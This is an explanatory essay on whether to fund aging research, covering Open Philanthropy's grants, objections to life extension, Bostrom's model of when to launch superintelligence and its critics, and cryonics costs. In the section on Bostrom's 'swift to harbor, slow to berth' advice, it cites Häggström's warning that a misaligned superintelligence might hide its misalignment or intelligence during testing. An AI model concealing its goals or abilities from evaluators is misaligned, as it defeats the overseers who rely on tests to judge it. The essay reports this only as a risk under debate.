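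Open Philanthropy thought the best case for funding aging research was moderate life extension. Its default view was that death and impairment from normal aging are undesirable, but it had some concerns that indefinite life extension would entrench power and culture. Staff disagreed about whether indefinite extension would be good. They saw no promising route to it in the next few decades, and some thought digital emulation was more likely than medicine to achieve it.

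Beckstead forecast with at least 93% confidence that, by the start of 2067, the medical community will not accept that any set of treatments adds 25 years or more to the average life of adults who are healthy apart from normal aging. Diet, exercise and existing treatments don't count. The forecast doesn't apply if something such as transformative AI speeds up science to a historically exceptional degree.

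The forecast is less pessimistic than it sounds. A treatment invented in 2055 could work perfectly and still fail the test, because twelve years might be too short to convince doctors of a 25-year gain. Beckstead also gave success a chance of up to 7%. Aging kills so many people that even this chance could justify a lot of spending, if the spending made success noticeably more likely.

Fight Aging! argued that the report and the escape velocity argument reach different conclusions because they rest on different expectations about lifespan. In its view, medicine has made only small gains because it treats the late symptoms of aging, and therapies that repair the underlying damage will soon add decades. That would change the calculation, but the post cites no trial results to support it. Another critic argued that researchers already have a long list of drugs that might slow aging, but lack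 the money to test them and a reliable measure of biological age. Someone replied that drug companies have every reason to test promising candidates themselves. That is true of new drugs, but much less so of cheap old ones like metformin.

### The grants to Irina Conboy

The investigation led Open Philanthropy to make grants, including $5 million over five years to Irina Conboy's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy called her planned research the most promising its advisors had found in the field. Conboy studies how old blood holds back tissue repair. The report had highlighted related work in which scientists surgically join old and young mice so they share a blood supply. The old animals' organs work better afterward, but nobody had tested whether the mice live longer in good health.

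The laboratory received another $304,000 in 2019 to study the effects of removing some constituents of blood. Open Philanthropy's *University of California, Berkeley — Aging Research (Irina Conboy) (2023)* records a further $3,042,600 over three years for tools to trace how diluting the blood of mice changes their tissues. The three grants total about $8.3 million, which is substantial for one laboratory but small for Open Philanthropy. In early 2020, a search of its grants database for "aging" found $7.7 million in grants, compared with $108.6 million for criminal justice reform.

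### Existential risk, private money and replacement

Many effective altruists who find the case for aging research convincing find the case for another cause stronger. A commenter on *Why isn’t radical life extension the focus of EA?* observed that nearly everyone who would rank aging above global health would also rank existential risk above both. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can still cure aging if humanity survives. The commenter thought aging might come first for someone who took a person-affecting view, cared about the long term and expected advanced AI to arrive late, but called that combination unusual.

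The argument for prioritizing existential risk has merit, but it applies equally against malaria nets, which effective altruists fund generously. Anyone who splits their giving between existential risk and present suffering still has to compare aging research with nets. Turchin and colleagues say that work on aging complements work on existential risk and should not replace it.

A more specific objection is that aging research can attract private money, because billionaires also age, while poor people, animals and future generations can't pay for their own protection. Another commenter on the same post listed Google's company Calico, the startup Altos Labs, donations from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and a Saudi fund worth up to $1 billion a year. Funding has continued. Brown University's *Transformative $37 million investment will create alliance to advance breakthroughs* (2026)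 announced a partnership to carry aging research from the laboratory into clinical trials, and AFAR, a US foundation for aging research, has awarded a total of $6.75 million to eighteen early-career scientists.

But private investors have little reason to pay for trials of drugs whose patents have expired, because patients can buy a competitor's cheap version. Kennedy and Klemin (2026) make this argument in *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund* for Coefficient Giving's new $135 million fund, which will test new uses for old drugs. The fund concentrates on diseases that place a heavy burden on poorer countries, so a trial of metformin against aging would not fit it well. The same economic argument applies to such a trial, though, which makes it a better use of donations than the laboratories that billionaires already support.

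A third objection is that, on an impersonal view of whose lives count, one happy person living 700 years is no better than ten happy people living 70 years each, because the total is the same. One reply is that the ten lives contain ten childhoods and ten declines. If each life includes 20 years of growing up and 10 years of poor health, the ten people get 400 healthy adult years between them, while one person who went through each stage once would get 670.

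That reply assumes that healthy adult years are the ones that matter, but many people would count childhood among the best years. A stronger reply is that longer lives would mostly not prevent births. Couples rarely wait for an old person to die before having a child, and in most countries birth rates are falling for other reasons. The replacement argument would be strong only if the world's population had reached a hard limit.

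### What long lives would do to society

If aging ended, the effects on society could matter more than the years of life gained. The *Aging research* page recommends a 2020 essay on these effects by Matthew Barnett, who thought effective altruists had neglected them. He expected an end to retirement and health care as we know them, faster economic growth and more careful planning for the distant future. He also expected more inequality and slower change in values, since the same people could run large companies for generations. He didn't claim that the overall effect would be good, but he argued that such large effects deserve study either way, partly because a society that expects them can prepare.

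One worry about life extension is that it would entrench power, for example by letting a dictator rule indefinitely. Anders Sandberg studied past dictatorships and found that life extension would have lengthened them only slightly on average, because dictators often lose power for reasons other than old age. But a single ruler who avoided coups and assassins for 300 years could do more harm than dozens of ordinary dictators.

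A harder objection to dismiss is that ending aging would entrench culture, and would slow moral progress if that progress depends on older people dying. A reader replied to Barnett with research on eight public opinion questions. On all but two, gay marriage and marijuana, opinion changed more because younger people replaced older ones than because individuals changed their minds. On average, the effect of replacement was about twice as large.

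Barnett doubted that this change in values is reliably progress. Each generation approves of the values that produced it, so each sees history as improvement. He also cited evidence that aging itself makes people more prejudiced, which a treatment might prevent. Neither point removes the problem, because a society that is unsure whether its grandchildren will be wiser can still want to leave them room to correct its mistakes.

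Another reply to Barnett was that medicine will eventually control aging anyway, so donors can only make that happen sooner. Having the social effects a few years earlier would hardly matter in the long run. Barnett answered that timing could matter a great deal if humanity is about to make decisions that are hard to reverse, because whether people had already stopped aging could affect who makes those decisions and what they value.

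### Where funders and trials stand in 2026

Aging remains a minor interest of effective altruist funders. Coefficient Giving still lists the 2017 report among its science fund's research, but the fund's stated aim is to support broadly applicable biology, much as the report recommended. Global health gets far more funding. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that in August Coefficient Giving made its largest grant yet for malaria nets, to pay for campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

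Advocates of aging research could apply to Coefficient Giving, whose *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) invites outsiders to propose new funds for important, underfunded problems in global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea and $10 million to $50 million or more to scale one up. Applicants proposing a fund for aging would have to explain what a given sum would achieve, which existing estimates mostly assume.

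Work on the first of the report's four goals has reached human patients. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) describes the first treatment of a participant in a trial of cellular reprogramming, which tries to return old cells to a younger state. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (National Geographic, 2026) describes an April injection of one such treatment, ER-100, into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. By October, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) was reporting possible success with an experimental eye therapy.

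When researchers tested the drug rentosertib in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, six "aging clocks" that estimate biological age from proteins gave younger readings. But Garth (2026) points out in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that slower aging is hard to distinguish from successful treatment of the disease. A clock might give a younger reading for a patient whose lungs are recovering even if the rest of the body were aging as fast as before.

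These trials fit the report's guess that some treatments could arrive within 10 to 20 years. They are barely relevant to Beckstead's forecast, because restoring cells in one eye or changing the reading on a protein-based aging clock is very far from adding 25 years to the average lifespan. The forecast is more likely to fail because of AI, for which Beckstead made an exception.

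## Whether the hope of ending aging justifies faster AI

In Bostrom's fable of the dragon, the missile is certain to work, so delay only means more deaths. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, is less reliable. It might end aging within years by speeding up medical research. It might also kill everyone if its makers fail to align it, or make it pursue goals people would endorse. This is why people who think death is bad still disagree about whether to build superintelligence soon.

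### Bostrom's surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He takes a person-affecting view, so he doesn't count future generations, and he leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because without a cure for aging nearly everyone alive today will die within decades. Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation.

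His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If success gave people a remaining life expectancy of only 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

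### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, to 45%. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting a year is worthwhile because it raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to about 54% (97.5% of 55%). If the risk is already 10%, another year cuts it only to 9%, and the person's chance falls from 90% to 89%, so it is better to launch. The break-even risk is just under 19%.

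The table shows the best delay for several starting risks. The last column, calculated from Bostrom's formula, gives the risk remaining after that delay.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Risk left after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
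| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years instead of 31, an error that a LessWrong commenter found by rebuilding the model.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough when progress is fast, and waiting achieves little when there is hardly any progress. But the risks in the last column are very high. For example, with 10% progress a year, someone who waits for the optimal time in the model still launches with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

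The model also exaggerates the loss from waiting over the next decade. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But he also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is 0.8% a year in a population of about 8 billion. The current rate is lower because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, the break-even risk in the middle row drops from 19% to about 6%. That risk would rise again as today's population aged, so under the formula, launching eventually is still better, but much less urgent.

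Discounting the future also favors waiting. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lowers the limit in the simple model from 97% to 44%. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%, and launching now is best again.

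Bostrom also counts later years as worth less than earlier ones, using a gentler curve than the square root discussed earlier. With all three adjustments, the optimal wait for a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year is 8.4 years, close to the 9.4 years in the table. The adjustments partly cancel out, which supports his view that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on the details. But all these versions use the same high death rate and give no weight to future generations.

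### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A more realistic version of the model separates the time before superintelligence exists from a possible pause between building it and deploying it. Safety researchers have to work on weaker systems until superintelligence exists, but then they can study the superintelligent system itself, test it in confinement and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns.

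He advises reaching the capability quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of his scenarios, even speeding up the first stage is worthwhile because it brings this productive pause sooner. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause is only good if the pause happens. He likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. He worries that a government ban could drive work into military or secret programs, or become permanent. But he estimates that any lead will be only a few months, and some of the pauses he recommends are much longer. For those, the leader would need rivals or governments to agree, and moving quickly in the first stage leaves less time to arrange that.

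The advice also assumes that researchers can learn the truth about the system by testing it. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its intelligence. In that case, the first months with the finished system could be the most dangerous.

### What the model leaves out about the future

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view and reached a very different priority. Bostrom now summarizes the paper as showing that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. The two papers are compatible, because a 50-year delay would deprive most people alive today of their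 chance at a very long life but take almost nothing from humanity's long-term future.

Many LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* were about this choice of view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

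Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it should be given some weight alongside others. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not minding whether humanity goes extinct.

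Another commenter's calculation supports Habryka: even modest concern for future generations lengthens the recommended wait from months to about a decade. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a purely selfish person would wait 8 months before launch and could expect 1,120 years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 6%.

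### Gambling with other people's lives

A gain in average life expectancy is a poor reason to accept a 97% chance that everyone dies. One commenter noticed that Bostrom, in a footnote, lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, his gamble is therefore equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, yet it would at least leave survivors who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody.

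Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under the model's assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing a random group of people might be morally different from letting technology advance. That is true, but a developer who launches a system with a large known chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. The commenter also pointed out that the problem remains in the models that allow waiting. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in these models is when the risk is still 32%.

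The surgery analogy fails on consent, because a patient chooses an operation for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström thinks the developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that analyzing a choice can inform it without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

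Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that people care about more than how long they themselves live. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom responded that although concern for children favors waiting, concern for aging parents favors hurrying, and that AI could help explain the world to people. In the paper, he suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. But Häggström points out that this covers only people who are already alive.

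Häggström also guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey. Another commenter mentioned research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad, but someone with that view could still refuse to risk extinction.

Some commenters worried about outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled an aligned superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and life extension would make each person endure it for longer. Bostrom's model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would favor waiting if more time made them less likely.

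### Ending aging without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that the case for hurrying AI would be much weaker if ordinary medicine could end aging. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and a commenter complained that he treats the chance as close to zero in his main results. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Beckstead's pessimistic forecast for medicine without transformative AI suggests that Bostrom's assumption is reasonable for the next few decades. It is least reasonable for the longest waits in Bostrom's tables, because they leave medicine the most time to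 improve.

### Yudkowsky's position

Although Yudkowsky opposes death, he is one of the strongest opponents of building superintelligence. He and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. They seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, but only after a long delay in which genetic engineering produces people smart enough to manage it safely.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that the choice is now or never, and say that "the dice for superhuman AI are dramatically loaded against us". They write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. They urge anyone who cares about people alive today to speed up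 other methods instead.

Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how high the risk is. Even in Bostrom's simple model, if the risk starts at 99% and safety doesn't improve, the best choice is never to launch. With 10% safety progress a year, the best choice is to wait about 16 years. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore has a selfish reason to oppose a race to superintelligence, while someone who thinks the risk is 5% and cares only about people alive today has a reason to support one.

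Yudkowsky has also offered cryonics as an alternative to faster AI. *Martin Randall's Shortform* quotes the Twitter comments Yudkowsky was answering. One person wanted to live forever and thought AI offered the best chance, and another said that anyone who unnecessarily delays AI "has an enormous amount of blood on their hands". According to Randall's *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, Yudkowsky answered that signing up for cryonics is better than "immanentizing the eschaton", an old phrase for trying to create heaven on earth. The LessWrong post *Saying the quiet part out loud* mentions a similar argument, that cryonics followed by certainly aligned AI is worth more than a chance of aligned AI in our lifetimes.

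That argument depends on the odds too. Suppose cryonics has a 5% chance of working. For a woman who will die within a few years, a launch now is a far better bet than cryonics if it has a 50% chance of success, but a worse one if it has only a 1% chance. A young person who expects to survive the wait has much less need for either.

### Is cryonics still worth buying?

If superintelligence is close, cryonics may not be worth buying. Randall expected more rationalists to conclude this and was surprised not to see them change their minds in public. In 2025, a commenter on *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* reran a cost-benefit script for signing up, assuming that longevity escape velocity arrives in 2030, and found that signing up was not worth its cost at any age. The script also assumed that cryonics has a 5% chance of working and that a revived person would live about 4,000 years.

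The main reason is that few customers would die before the cure arrived. Suppose a 40-year-old has a 1% chance of dying in the next five years. If he would then have a 5% chance of revival, signing up has a one in 2,000 chance of saving his life. If a life is worth $7 million, Hanson's figure, that chance is worth $3,500, or $700 a year. That would justify the $300 a year that Yudkowsky paid when he was young, but not the $1,900 that another customer was quoted. So whether signing up is worthwhile depends more on price than the script's verdict suggests.

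The calculation is different for someone about to die. Hanson's break-even chance of 0.8% is calculated from the point of death, so an early cure for aging doesn't change it. Preservation works as insurance for people who die shortly before the cure.

Fast progress in AI may improve the odds for people in cryonic storage, because storage would need to last for much less time. If it had to last only ten years, and its chance of doing so were 90% instead of the 40% in the earlier example, the overall chance of success would rise from 2.9% to 6.6%. A 50% risk that AI kills everyone, including the people in storage, would halve that to 3.3%.
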